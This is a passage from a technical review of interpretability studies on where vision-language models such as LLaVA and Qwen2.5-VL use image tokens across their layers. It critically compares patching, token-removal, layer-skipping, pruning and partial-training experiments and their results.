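A patch creates a combination of hidden states that no photograph could produce. For example, the question tokens may encode that the cup is on the left while the image tokens encode that it is on the right. The answer then shows which source the model follows when the two disagree, but the model may weigh them differently when they agree.

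Tokens can contribute to the answer in a normal run even if patching them never changes it. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the image tokens add 8 to the logit of the correct one while the question tokens add 3. If a patch makes the question tokens add their 3 to the other answer instead, the logits become 8 and 3, and the other answer has a probability of $1/(1+e^{5})$, or about 0.007. The restoration score is then close to zero, even though the question tokens supplied 3 of the correct answer's 11 points in the normal run.

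Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, report results that look like such a hidden contribution. They used pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and patched in states from a picture of the object in its usual colour. They patched one chosen layer in each of nine models, with 100 examples per model. Patching the text tokens alone changed the answer to the usual colour in 0–2% of examples. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching the image tokens alone changed 57 of the 100 answers to the usual colour, and patching all positions changed 82. At least 25 answers therefore changed only when the image tokens and other positions were patched together, although the text tokens had no effect by themselves. In six of the nine models, patching the image tokens alone produced at least 99% of the effect of patching all positions, which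 supports the direct route for colours.

Patching all positions at a layer gives the later layers exactly the states of the other run, so the answer has to match the other run's whichever layer is patched. The effect therefore doesn't prove that the chosen layer matters for the decision, although Nooralahzadeh and colleagues treat it as proof.

They also found that patching the last position changed 0–1% of answers in this way, and concluded that the technique fails in vision-language models. Their choice of layers is a more likely reason for the low rate. They chose layers by finding where the logit lens ranks the colour in the picture above the usual colour, which in Qwen2-VL-7B happens at layer 19.8 on average. Cui and colleagues found that patching the last position in this model has no effect before layer 20 and transfers the colour from layer 23 onward.

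The choice of positions can also cause a false negative. When Cui and colleagues exchanged the image tokens of the left and right squares, the answer did not reliably change. It did change when they also exchanged the strips of background around the squares. Position information in this model extends well beyond the object, so the first patch left much of it in place. After they removed the position information that comes from the vision encoder, exchanging the squares alone changed the answer, but only at layers 11–20. The backbone had apparently formed its own representation of the squares' order, whose effect on the answer became visible only after the encoder's position information was removed.

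Measures based on probability can fail when the model's most likely word is outside the expected set. In the noise test on synthetic localization, the restoration score was only 0.08, even though the correct direction always ranked first among the four permitted answers. The most likely word overall was "center" in 399 of 400 cases. It had already been "center" in 184 cases with the intact image, so the unnatural combination of states strengthened an existing tendency.

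Finally, patching needs pairs in which the model answers both images correctly, because otherwise there is no correct answer to transfer. For recognition in photographs, this left 61 pairs for Qwen3-VL-4B. For the spatial tasks in photographs, mirroring also restricted the test to answers of "left" and "right". The results therefore describe only how these models reach correct answers. Wrong answers might come from the same route carrying wrong information or from a different route, and these pairs can't show which.

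## Swapping or removing image tokens layer by layer

In the patching experiments, answers to recognition questions depended on the image tokens until deep in the network, while answers about spatial relations stopped depending on them after the middle layers. Other visual tasks may depend on the image tokens at different layers, since counting shapes and copying a word from a sign require different details of an image. In *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2025) swapped the image tokens in one layer at a time to find the layers that matter most to each of four tasks. Other researchers remove the image tokens from a chosen layer onwards and record which tasks the model can still do.

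### Exchanging the image at a single layer

While a model generates an answer, it stores the keys and values of all earlier positions at every layer, so that it need not compute them again for each new token. Shi and colleagues took pairs of images that differ in one respect. At one layer $k$, they replaced the stored keys and values of the first image's tokens with those of the second. For a single attention head, the attention output at the answering position $N$ becomes

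$$a_N^{k} = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}} \tilde\alpha_{N,j}\,\tilde v_j^{k} + \sum_{j \notin \mathcal{I}} \tilde\alpha_{N,j}\,v_j^{k}$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of image tokens, $\tilde v_j^{k}$ are the second image's values, $v_j^{k}$ are the unchanged values at the other positions, and $\tilde\alpha_{N,j}$ are the attention weights recalculated with the new keys. At every other layer, position $N$ still attends to the first image.

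A causal patch at layer 12 also changes the image tokens at all later layers, because each layer builds on the one before. The exchange, by contrast, changes only what the answering positions take from the image at layer 12. The question tokens keep the states they formed with the first image, so the exchange tests the direct route from the image to the answering positions, not the route through the question tokens.

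The change rate is the percentage of pairs in which the answer changes after the exchange. The criterion for a change differs between tasks. The table lists each criterion and the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers.

| Task | Difference between the images | What counts as a change | Peak layer (relative depth) | Change rate at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | A photograph with the object, or a blank canvas | The model answers "No" when asked if the object is present | Highest in layers 0–10, with effects in almost all layers | – |
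| Counting | Number of objects in a synthetic scene | The number in the answer changes | 12 (0.43) | 87.4% |
| Locating | Position of the same object | The predicted box matches the object's box in the second image | 18 (0.64) | 100% |
| Reading text | Word on a blank canvas | The text in the answer changes | 22 (0.79) | 92.8% |

Two boxes match if their overlap is more than half of the total area they cover. This test is strict because the answer has to match the second image. For counting and reading, any different answer qualifies, even a garbled one. The heights of the peaks therefore can't be compared between tasks, but their positions can.

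Shi and colleagues describe each function except recognition as confined to two or three layers. Their data for counting look less clear-cut. They give layer 12 as the peak in their results but layers 14–16 in their introduction. When they later needed all the layers with any effect on counting, they listed 10–17 and 20–23, which is 12 of the 28 layers.

They also found that removing the image tokens at one layer, without replacing them, usually had too little effect to interpret. The model can evidently read a word without using the image tokens at layer 22, yet swapping in a different word's tokens at that layer changes its answer. Swapping therefore shows which layer has the most influence when layers supply conflicting content, but the model may not need that layer to read the word.

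Yu and Lee place "visual grounding" in the first layers, but they mean encoding image content, not searching for an object, so the peak for locating objects doesn't contradict them. The test images had clean backgrounds, so the peak may not apply to cluttered scenes. Salazar and colleagues found that locating an object in photographs depends mostly on the question tokens, which swapping the image tokens leaves unchanged.

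The peak for reading text, at layer 22, is harder to fit into a three-stage account. Yu and Lee found that Qwen2-VL-7B, an earlier model with the same number of layers, depends on the answer token in layers 21–28. If the newer model has similar stages, it still takes in letters from the image while preparing its output.

### Does the order hold in other models?

Shi and colleagues removed all image tokens from a given layer onwards and tested LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL on standard benchmarks. The table shows some of their results. CV-Bench contains questions about counting, spatial relations, depth and distance, and POPE is the recognition test.

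| Model | Layers with image tokens | TextVQA | CV-Bench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | all 32 | 47.2 | 56.2 | 86.4 |
| | first 24 | 44.8 | 56.4 | 86.4 |
| | first 16 | 18.1 | 53.7 | 86.0 |
| | first 12 | 13.1 | 43.0 | 83.2 |
| | first 8 | 9.7 | 37.2 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | all 28 | 82.8 | 80.8 | 86.1 |
| | first 24 | 74.1 | 81.0 | 86.3 |
| | first 20 | 15.3 | 80.6 | 86.2 |
| | first 16 | 13.8 | 69.1 | 79.5 |

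In both models, text reading fails first and recognition fails last, but the depths differ. LLaVA-1.5-7B keeps most of its TextVQA score when it has image tokens only up to a relative depth of 0.75, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses most of its score when it has them only up to 0.71.

Text reading is also the first ability to fail in LLaVA-1.5-13B, but the others don't follow the same order. With image tokens in only the first 20 of its 40 layers, its POPE score falls from 85.9 to 74.9, while its CV-Bench score falls by less than two points. CV-Bench also mixes counting with questions about relations, so these results can't confirm that counting comes before locating, and the evidence for that comes from the exchange experiments.

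A training experiment gives some further support for a link between layers and tasks. Shi and colleagues trained small add-on matrices on spatial questions in all layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in only the 12 layers that affect counting, or in only the other 16. Counting accuracy rose from 68.0 to 70.9 with all layers, 72.6 with the 12 counting layers, and 69.0 with the other 16. Training the counting layers was not better for every task, since it gave slightly lower accuracy on distance questions than training the other 16 (86.8 against 87.1). However, most of the counting layers lie in the middle of the network, and the experiment didn't compare them with a different set of middle layers.

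### Reinforcement learning and the middle layers

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) used the same kinds of image pairs to find where reinforcement learning changes a vision-language model. In this form of training, which usually follows supervised training on examples, a model writes out its reasoning and receives a reward when the final answer is correct. The study compared models before and after reinforcement learning in three published training recipes, all based on Qwen models.

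Before either phase, they mapped visual functions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, dividing its layers into thirds (0–9, 10–18 and 19–27). Recognition was concentrated in the early third. Locating, counting and reading text depended on the early and middle thirds. The result for reading disagrees with the peak for reading at layer 22 in the same model, which falls in the last third.

A difference in procedure may explain part of this. Li and colleagues describe replacing the hidden states of the image tokens at one layer and letting the computation continue, as in causal patching, so an exchange at layer 5 can change an answer even if the model reads the word at layer 22. That accounts for the strong early effects but not for a weak effect in layers 19–22, where a patch should still be early enough to change the answer.

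After reinforcement learning, the reasoning tokens in all three models paid more attention to the image tokens in the middle and late layers, and about the same in the early layers. The weight changes in the middle and late layers were also concentrated in fewer directions than those from supervised training. As the knockouts on video models demonstrated, attention weights alone don't show that the extra attention carries useful content. If it does, training can change how deep into its layers a model keeps using image information.

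To test whether these layers are responsible for the improvement, Li and colleagues built hybrids from the models before and after reinforcement learning, taking each third of the layers from one or the other. One measure counts a maths question as solved only if the model gets it right both from the image and from a written description shown with a black image. Taking the middle and late thirds from the model after reinforcement learning raised this score by 4, 5 and 3 points in the three recipes. Taking the early and middle thirds from that model raised it by 8, 4 and 2 points, so these results don't identify the late layers as the main source of the improvement.

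They also repeated the reinforcement learning with one third of the layers frozen:

| Layers frozen during reinforcement learning | Solved from both image and description | Text-only maths |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21 | 26 |
| None | 29 | 34 |
| Early third | 31 | 36 |
| Middle third | 29 | 38 |
| Late third | 27 | 34 |

With the late third of its layers frozen, the model still gained 6 and 8 points over its starting scores. The table therefore doesn't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the gains disappear when the late layers can't change. Most of the improvement seems able to develop in whichever layers remain trainable.

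### Discarding image tokens after the early layers

Researchers first removed image tokens to save computation. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024) introduced FastV, which ranks the image tokens in an early layer by the attention they receive from the last position and discards the lowest-ranked ones. In *VisiPruner*'s comparison, a FastV setting that cuts computation for visual attention by 87.3% lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 62.0 to 57.5 on GQA and from 85.9 to 81.0 on POPE. TextVQA had a smaller drop, from 58.2 to 56.2.

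FastV keeps the image tokens that receive the most attention, and these can still supply information through the last layer. Neo and colleagues found most of the information about a small object in roughly 33 tokens, so a model can lose hundreds of others without losing the object. FastV's result is therefore evidence of redundancy between tokens, but it doesn't show at which layer the model stops using the image.

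*VisiPruner* removes access to the image at chosen depths and, from the results, divides processing in LLaVA-1.5-7B into three phases: the shallow layers identify the task from the text, the middle layers transfer content from a few image tokens, and the deep layers work on the wording of the answer. The first phase contradicts Zhang and colleagues' account, in which information moves early from the image to the question.

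The disagreement turns on the side effect of knockouts, in which blocked attention weights shift to the remaining tokens. To separate this from the loss of image content, the *VisiPruner* experiments moved all the attention that a text token gives to the image onto one image token $m$:

$$A'_{i,j} = \begin{cases} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{I}} A_{i,v} & \text{if } j = m \\ 0 & \text{for all other image tokens} \end{cases}$$

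Attention to text then stays the same, but 575 of the 576 image tokens can't contribute. The table gives the resulting GQA scores, and the intact model scores 61.95.

| Layers affected | Attention to the image blocked | Attention moved to one image token |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 57.41 | 61.98 |
| 1–7 | 57.18 | 61.51 |
| 9–15 | 51.73 | 49.42 |

In the early layers, a single image token recovers almost all of the performance lost by blocking the image, and it matters little which token receives the attention. In the middle layers, a single token recovers nothing, so the loss there comes from missing content. Most of the early loss comes from layer 1, since blocking the image in layers 2–7 lowered the average score across four benchmarks and two LLaVA models only from 72.6 to 72.1.

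This is the best evidence so far that some of the early effect in Zhang and colleagues' knockouts was an artefact of the method. It isn't conclusive, because they hypothesised that the first transfer carries general information about the whole image, and any one token may hold enough of that after CLIP has mixed information between patches. Another limitation is that the merging results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in which the first drop was small.

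The shallow layers appear to depend on the image to some extent. In another table in *VisiPruner*, removing access to the image in layers 1–7 lowered the score on MME, a broad test of perception, from 1,507.6 to 1,411.2. The GQA score in the same row, 61.5, matches that of the run with merged attention, so the disturbance of attention weights probably didn't cause the drop. Later layers may make up for the lost early transfer on most questions, but not all.

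The evidence that shallow layers recognise the task comes mainly from a few prompts. For "What kind of apple is this?", the logit lens at the last position produced words like "typen" at layer 7, among many unrelated fragments. For "How many cars are there in the image?", it produced "number" from around layer 9. These words indicate that information about the question has reached the last position, but a text-only model might produce them too. A proper test would compare many tasks and include questions without an image.

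In the middle layers, a few image tokens carry most of the content. Blocking the 10% of image tokens with the most attention in layers 9–15 lowered the GQA score to 54.09, while blocking the 10% with the least left it at 61.93. The pruning method therefore measures how much the attention output at the last position changes when one image token is removed, and keeps only the tokens whose removal has a clear effect, about 10 of 576 on average. This step lowered the GQA score by 0.7 points.

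The deep phase begins later than it would if the layers were divided into equal thirds. Discarding all image tokens from layer 20 onwards lowered the GQA score to 59.13, but discarding them from layer 26 onwards left it at 61.91. When the method set the exit point separately for each input, the average was layer 23.9. The full procedure, which also cuts visual attention in the early layers, lowered TextVQA from 58.2 to 55.2 and GQA from 62.0 to 60.3.

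### Late removal and the form of the answer

In *PlaM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) blocked five models' access to the image from a given layer onwards, trying every possible layer as the starting point. They also found three stages, which they call separation of image and text, alignment and fusion, and late degradation and absorption. They think that in the last stage the text tokens have absorbed the visual features, so further access to the image adds little.

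Their scores include the case where the model can't attend to the image at any layer, which makes it possible to calculate how much of the image's contribution survives. If $S(k)$ is the score when image tokens are unavailable from layer $k$ onwards, and $L$ is the number of layers, the share retained is

$$G(k) = \frac{S(k) - S(1)}{S(L+1) - S(1)}$$

A value of 0 means the model does no better than without the image, and 1 means it has lost no performance. The table gives this value for two of the models at the same relative depths. Both benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. MMBench covers perception and reasoning, and SEED-Bench-2-Plus covers charts, maps and web pages.

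| Benchmark | Form of the answer | LLaVA-1.5-7B, image in first 16 of 32 layers | LLaVA-1.5-7B, first 24 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first 14 of 28 layers | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (English) | choice of option | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| POPE | yes or no | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | choice of option | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| GQA | word or phrase | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.70 |

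These shares may be slightly too high. Removing the image at layer 1 disturbs attention for reasons unrelated to the image's content, as the merging experiment showed, and this could lower the score without an image.

LLaVA-1.5-7B has extracted the image information required for three of the four benchmarks by the middle of the network. Its MMBench score rises most steeply as layers 8–12 gain access to the image, a range close to the middle phase in *VisiPruner*. Qwen2.5-VL-7B needs the image deeper into the network, which agrees with Yu and Lee's finding that the middle stages of Qwen2-VL extend deeper than those of LLaVA.

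Results on GQA don't fit the idea of a late stage in which the text has already absorbed the image, because scores fall when image tokens are removed in late layers. When image tokens are available only in the first 21 of its 28 layers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 52.60 instead of 60.35. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers, comes within a point of its full score only when the image tokens remain available through layer 33.

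One possible reason is the form of the answer. GQA answers are often words that don't appear in the question, so there may be no listed option where image content can collect. Two studies that kept image tokens in only the first 20 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B make this more convincing. Shi and colleagues found that TextVQA fell from 82.8 to 15.3, while Wang, Liu and colleagues found no loss on SEED-Bench-2-Plus (70.36 against 70.27), a multiple-choice benchmark that also uses text-rich images. The late layers may therefore matter more for copying written text into an answer than for understanding it. The benchmarks contain different images and questions, so the ideal test would ask the same questions with and without options.

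Some of the lost accuracy on GQA may also reflect changes in wording. In *VisiPruner*, pruning changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to 1,125 of about 12,000 questions. Of these, 325 changed from right to wrong and 234 from wrong to right. In one case, the pruned model answered "computer" where the expected answer was "monitor". Access to the image in late layers may help the model choose between such words even after it has identified the object.

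Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the late plateau to language ability that the model lost when it learned to process images. They blended attention weights from the original language model into the late layers, which raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by 0.31 points on GQA and by 1.52 on MMStar, a benchmark designed to require the image. But they chose the best blend and starting layer separately for each benchmark, which can produce small gains by chance. The best starting layer for LLaVA ranged from 16 to 29, so these results don't show where a late stage starts either.

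### Why a model may tolerate removal

If a score stays the same after image tokens are removed, the text tokens may already hold their content, as absorption implies. The knockouts and patches support this explanation for questions about relations, but it works less well for writing out text. *VisiPruner* reports a test on MM-Vet, a benchmark with longer answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B processed the prompt normally, then generated its answers without the stored image tokens at any layer. The score for reading text fell from 23.9 to 13.5, while the score for recognition fell only from 36.1 to 33.1. The text tokens had already absorbed much of what recognition required, but not the letters.

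The removed tokens may instead carry information that other tokens or layers also supply. In the two LLaVA models, hiding either half of the image tokens in the shallow layers changed the average score of 72.6 by at most 0.2 points. Such redundancy also limits what can be inferred from experiments that skip computation on image tokens but leave them available to the text.

Some benchmarks barely require the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 33.78 without the image on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, and 36.44 with it. Shi and colleagues treat stable or slightly better scores on MMMU and ScienceQA after image tokens were removed as a sign that more than half of the layers are redundant for visual processing in these tasks. But removing the tokens at any depth could hardly have lowered LLaVA's MMMU score by much. The same problem may affect the TextVQA scores in *VisiPruner*, where LLaVA-1.5-7B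 still reached 51.1 with the image blocked in layers 9–15. The intact model scored 58.2 in *VisiPruner* but 47.2 in the removal experiments of Shi and colleagues, so the prompts probably differed, and one of them may have included some of the image's text.

A model can also keep using image tokens that it could do without. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the image from the last eight layers left the POPE score unchanged, yet replacing a photograph with a blank canvas at one layer at a time affected recognition at almost every layer, including some deep ones. Both tests use questions about whether an object is present. Removal therefore shows how early a model could stop using the image without losing accuracy, which may be well before it actually stops.

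## Skipping layers and training only some of them

Withholding image tokens from the early layers, rather than removing them from the late ones, tests how late a model can start using the image. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments on several open-weight models, two of which were then retrained with half or more of the backbone frozen. It concludes that the models combine image and text in a limited range of middle layers, which already formed abstract representations of text before the models learned to process images.

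### Copying image states past a run of layers

To skip the layers from $l$ up to $l'$, Palacios and colleagues copy the hidden states of the image tokens at layer $l$ to layer $l'$. In between, the text tokens cannot attend to the image:

$$x_j^{(l')} = x_j^{(l)}, \qquad A_{ij}^{(m)} = -\infty \quad \text{for } i \in \mathcal{T},\; j \in \mathcal{V},\; l \le m < l'$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of image positions, $\mathcal{T}$ the set of text positions and $A$ the attention scores before the softmax. The text tokens pass through every layer, so if the image tokens skip layers from the first onwards, the image in effect enters the backbone late.

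Attention knockout only stops the text tokens from attending to the image tokens. The image tokens still attend to one another and pass through the feed-forward modules, so after the blocked layers the text tokens can attend to fully updated image states. If skipping lowers the score but knockout over the same layers does not, the drop comes from not updating the image tokens in those layers.

Scores are averages over six benchmarks, with 2,000 questions from each, on a scale where 1 is the intact model's performance and 0 is its performance without the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B, InternVL2-8B and the 36-layer LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B (OneVision) all stayed above 0.9 when their first six layers were skipped. Performance dropped to chance only when about half the network was skipped. Skipping five consecutive layers did the most damage near layer 8 in LLaVA (a relative depth of about 0.25), layer 16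 in OneVision (0.44) and layer 12 in InternVL2 (0.38), and had little effect at either end of the network.

In LLaVA, skipping and knockout did similar damage at similar depths. In OneVision, blocking attention from the text to the image between layers 6 and 12 did no harm, but skipping these layers did a lot. Palacios and colleagues infer that OneVision processes the image by itself in these layers before passing image information to the text tokens. This would be an image stage inside the backbone, though it begins only after six layers that can be skipped for the image tokens with little harm.

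The damage may also occur because layer 13 normally receives image states that layers 6–12 have changed, and after skipping it receives older ones that may not suit it. *VisiPruner* reports a small example in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The GQA score was 61.40 when the image tokens skipped layer 26 but remained available to later layers, and 61.91 when the model dropped them from layer 26 onwards, so outdated image states did slightly more harm than having none. Skipping can therefore exaggerate how much a model needs a layer, which makes the small loss over the first six layers more convincing.

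### Early layers for words and for images

The same intervention had a very different effect on text. When Palacios and colleagues skipped a few early layers, performance on six text-only benchmarks fell nearly to chance. The models could lose four neighbouring layers without much harm only in the second half of the network.

They attribute the contrast to detokenization, the early joining of word pieces, which image tokens largely skip. The four-stage account of text models predicts this difference. *LatentLens* describes image tokens as entering the backbone in a state that resembles that of text tokens several layers in. It also shows that image tokens change more slowly. The cosine similarity between a token's state and its own input often falls below 0.4 by layer 4 for text tokens, but often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers for image tokens.

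The two skipping tests are not quite equivalent, however. The image test skips layers only for the image, while the text test skips them for all the text, including the question and the last position. Some of the collapse in the text test could therefore occur because the last position can no longer produce an answer. A closer match to the image test would place a written caption before the question and skip layers only for the caption.

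Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *ShortV* that depends less on this difference, because they compare layers within each kind of token. They froze either the image tokens or the text tokens in one layer of LLaVA-1.5 at a time and measured how much the output distribution changed. Frozen tokens skip the layer's updates, but other tokens can still attend to them. Freezing text tokens changed the output most in the first and last layers, while freezing image tokens changed it least in the first and the deep layers. Freezing the image tokens in the 19 least important of the 7B model's 32 layers preserved 99% of its average score, and freezing them in 24 layers preserved 92%.

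Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, suggest a reason why the early layers change image tokens so little. The vectors of image tokens in LLaVA are much longer than those of text tokens. If a layer adds a vector of length $a$ at a right angle to a hidden state of length $b$, the cosine similarity between the old and new states is

$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

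If a layer adds a vector perpendicular to a token's state, the cosine similarity between the state before and after the layer is 0.71 when the two vectors are equally long and 0.995 when the state is ten times as long as the addition. When Fan and colleagues shrank the image vectors to 1% of their length, the early layers changed them much as they change text, but the model understood images less well. They conclude that the connector lengthens the vectors so that image tokens bypass early processing. But the model was not trained on image vectors this short, which could also explain the worse understanding.

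A small change in a hidden state doesn't prove that a layer is unimportant, because all later layers build on that change. Yuan and colleagues found that cosine similarity makes early layers look more redundant than they are when judged by their effect on the output. Late layers can look less redundant than they are. *Attend, Transform, or Silence* (2026) reports that image states in late layers keep changing substantially while their influence on the answer declines, and that freezing them has little effect on performance.

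### Models trained with a late image

The first six layers include the four in which Yu and Lee's breed classifier was insensitive to the prompt. Image content may well reach the last position in these layers in an intact model, but the skipping results conflict with the idea that the model needs them to take in the image. The early drop that Zhang and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5-13B is harder to reconcile with those results, because skipping also stops the question from receiving image information in these layers. However, they measured the probability of the correct answer, which can fall a long way before the answer changes.

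*LLaVA-Mini* (2025) seems to contradict this, because removing image tokens in early layers destroyed LLaVA's ability to understand images. The results are compatible if the removed tokens don't return, since the middle layers then have no image tokens to process. When tokens only skip some layers, they are available again in the layers that follow.

Two groups trained LLaVA-1.5 with the image entering at a later layer, so that the model could adapt to the change. The table combines average scores from *DeepInsert* (Choraria, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and from Fan and colleagues. The last column is the average on tasks that require locating a described object. The two sets of averages use different benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

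| Layer where the image enters | Choraria and colleagues, 7B | Choraria and colleagues, 13B | Fan and colleagues, 7B | Fan and colleagues, locating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.2 | 60.5 | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| 4 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 53.2 | 56.4 |
| 6 | – | 60.4 | 52.9 | 56.0 |
| 8 | 56.9 | 59.6 | 51.9 | 52.7 |
| 10 | – | – | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| 12 | 54.9 | – | – | – |

The scores hold up to about layer 6, which agrees with the skipping experiments, and locating even improves. In *HiDrop*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) introduced the image into LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 9, pruned image tokens over the following layers, and discarded the rest after layer 25. They report performance equal to the original with about 90% fewer image tokens. The agreement between these studies is not fully independent, because *HiDrop*, *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* and *VisiPruner* share authors. Choraria and colleagues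 belong to a different group.

Retraining also shows that the processing normally done near layer 8 can partly move to later layers. A model retrained with the image entering at layer 12 cannot process the image in any of the layers that were most damaging to skip, yet it scored 61.1 on GQA, against 63.1 for the normal model. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores about 39 on GQA without an image, so the retrained model kept roughly 90% of what the image contributes. It lost more on MMBench, where its score dropped from 66.1 to 55.2. The depth at which a trained model combines image and text therefore depends partly on where the image entered during training.

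To locate things in an image, a model does seem to need its image tokens to exchange information with one another in the backbone. When Fan and colleagues trained a model without this exchange at any layer, its average on general benchmarks stayed at 58.7, but its locating score fell from 54.0 to 37.2. Removing the feed-forward updates of the image tokens instead lowered the general average by 0.9 points and the locating score by 3.4. *AdaVSkip* (2026) similarly found that the attention and feed-forward modules of one layer often need different amounts of computation on the image tokens. Skipping a whole layer combines the effects of skipping each module.

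### From the class of an object to the letter of the answer

Palacios and colleagues then examined what the last position holds at each depth. They took photographs of ten classes from each of seven classification datasets and asked the model to choose among ten lettered options. They varied the letters, so "dog" might be option A for one photograph and option B for the next. This let them tell whether two hidden states resemble each other because the photographs show the same class or because the answers have the same letter.

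For each hidden state they found the 30 nearest neighbours and counted how many came from the same class. The average, called label overlap, is

$$\chi^{l} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,\mathcal{N}_k^{l}(i) \cap \mathcal{C}(i)\,\big|$$

where $n$ is the number of photographs, $k$ is 30, $\mathcal{N}_k^{l}(i)$ is the set of nearest neighbours of photograph $i$ after layer $l$, and $\mathcal{C}(i)$ is the set of photographs in its class. With ten classes of equal size, random neighbours would give about 0.1.

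Label overlap rose to about 0.9 at layer 12 in LLaVA-7B, layer 20 in OneVision-4B and layer 16 in InternVL2-8B. At these layers, the states for photographs of the same class lie close together regardless of the correct option's letter. In later layers, the overlap fell below 0.4 as the states regrouped by that letter.

This supports Yu and Lee's claim that the form of the answer dominates the late layers, without relying on a classifier trained on a single prompt. As with their classifiers, the fall does not show that the model has lost information about the class, because nearest neighbours depend mainly on the largest differences between states.

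A second test used four benchmarks with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. A linear probe at the last position reached about the full model's accuracy near layer 14 in LLaVA, 16 in InternVL2 and 20 in OneVision, while the accuracy of the logit lens rose only in later layers. A linear probe can therefore read the answer before the output matrix can decode it. Palacios and colleagues say that the last layers both match the class to its letter and align the state with the output vocabulary, but the probe result fits only the alignment. The options in a multiple-choice benchmark change from question to question, so a single probe can succeed only by reading which option is correct. The model must have largely determined the correct option by the time the probe's accuracy levels off.

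### Images and captions with the same content

To find out what visual instruction tuning changes, Palacios and colleagues compared each question about an image with a version in which a caption replaced the image. Humans wrote the captions for two datasets, and another model wrote them for the other three. If a layer represents content the same way whether it comes from an image or a caption, prompts that are close together in the image version should also be close together in the caption version.

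Their measure, information imbalance, is

$$\Delta_{\text{img}\to\text{text}} = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^{\text{text}}_{i,\,n(i)}$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts and $n(i)$ is the nearest neighbour of prompt $i$ among the image versions. The term $r^{\text{text}}_{i,n(i)}$ is the rank of that same neighbour when one sorts the caption versions by their distance from prompt $i$. Suppose there are 3,000 prompts. If the neighbours have an average rank of 300, the imbalance is 0.2. If the two sets of states are unrelated, the average rank is about 1,500 and the imbalance is about 1. The reverse direction can give a different value, because one set of states may contain information that the other lacks.

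At the last position, instruction tuning brought the two versions much closer together in the middle layers. They aligned most strongly at about layers 6–13 in LLaVA-7B, 16–22 in OneVision-4B and 8–13 in InternVL2-8B. In OneVision's later layers, caption states predicted image states better than the reverse, so text remained the richer source after tuning.

Some of the similarity must come from the question, which is the same in both versions. But the question was also the same before tuning, so it doesn't easily explain the increase. Pairing each question with a caption of a different image would show how much similarity the question alone produces.

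For LLaVA-7B, Palacios and colleagues compared the average state of the last 30% of the image tokens with the average state of the caption's tokens. In the middle layers, the imbalance between the two fell from 0.47 before tuning to 0.33 afterwards. In the late layers, it was 0.13 before tuning and 0.14 afterwards. Tuning thus changed the middle layers more, but the image tokens were most similar to the captions in the late layers both before and after.

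### Training the middle layers alone

If tuning works mainly by aligning the middle layers, it should be enough to train those. Palacios and colleagues repeated the instruction tuning of two models, updating only layers 6–16 (counted from zero) in LLaVA-7B and only layers 8–25 in OneVision-4B. For comparison, they trained only the remaining layers, the stored word vectors and the output matrix. They also trained the connector in every run, and the vision encoder in every OneVision run. The table gives scores on 20 benchmarks as percentages of the fully tuned model's score.

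| Benchmarks | LLaVA, layers 6–16 | LLaVA, the other 21 layers | OneVision, layers 8–25 | OneVision, the other 18 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 98.2 | 92.5 | 101.2 | 98.5 |
| Open-ended questions | 100.2 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 95.0 |
| Matching captions to images | 101.1 | 95.1 | 100.3 | 100.5 |
| Writing captions | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| All | 98.9 | 93.7 | 100.4 | 98.0 |

Training only the middle layers is clearly enough to get nearly all of the benefit, and in LLaVA this means training about half as many layers. The advantage over training the remaining layers is much less impressive. In OneVision it is 2.4 points overall, and training the remaining layers gave slightly better results on both kinds of caption task. Since training the remaining layers also worked, learning to use images does not seem to be confined to the middle layers.

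These percentages also make both options look better than they are, because a model with very little tuning would still score well above zero. *Activating Distributed Visual Region within LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that tuning only the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 85.6% of the full score. The paper used different benchmarks and a different training method, but if the same 85.6% floor applied here, tuning layers 6–16 would recover about 92% of the gain above it, and tuning the other layers about 56%. By this measure, the middle layers have a substantial advantage in LLaVA, though tuning only the other layers would still give more than half of the gain.

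Damage to language ability may explain some of LLaVA's deficit. With only the outer layers trained, its average score on six text-only benchmarks was 91.7% of the fully tuned model's, compared with 99.4% when only layers 6–16 were trained. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 41.9 instead of 60.5. OneVision had no such loss, and its gap between the two options on image tasks was also smaller.

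The pattern across benchmarks suggests that language damage isn't the whole explanation. Palacios and colleagues defined a benchmark's reliance on the image as the share of the score that disappears without it:

$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{s_{\text{image and text}} - s_{\text{text only}}}{s_{\text{image and text}}}$$

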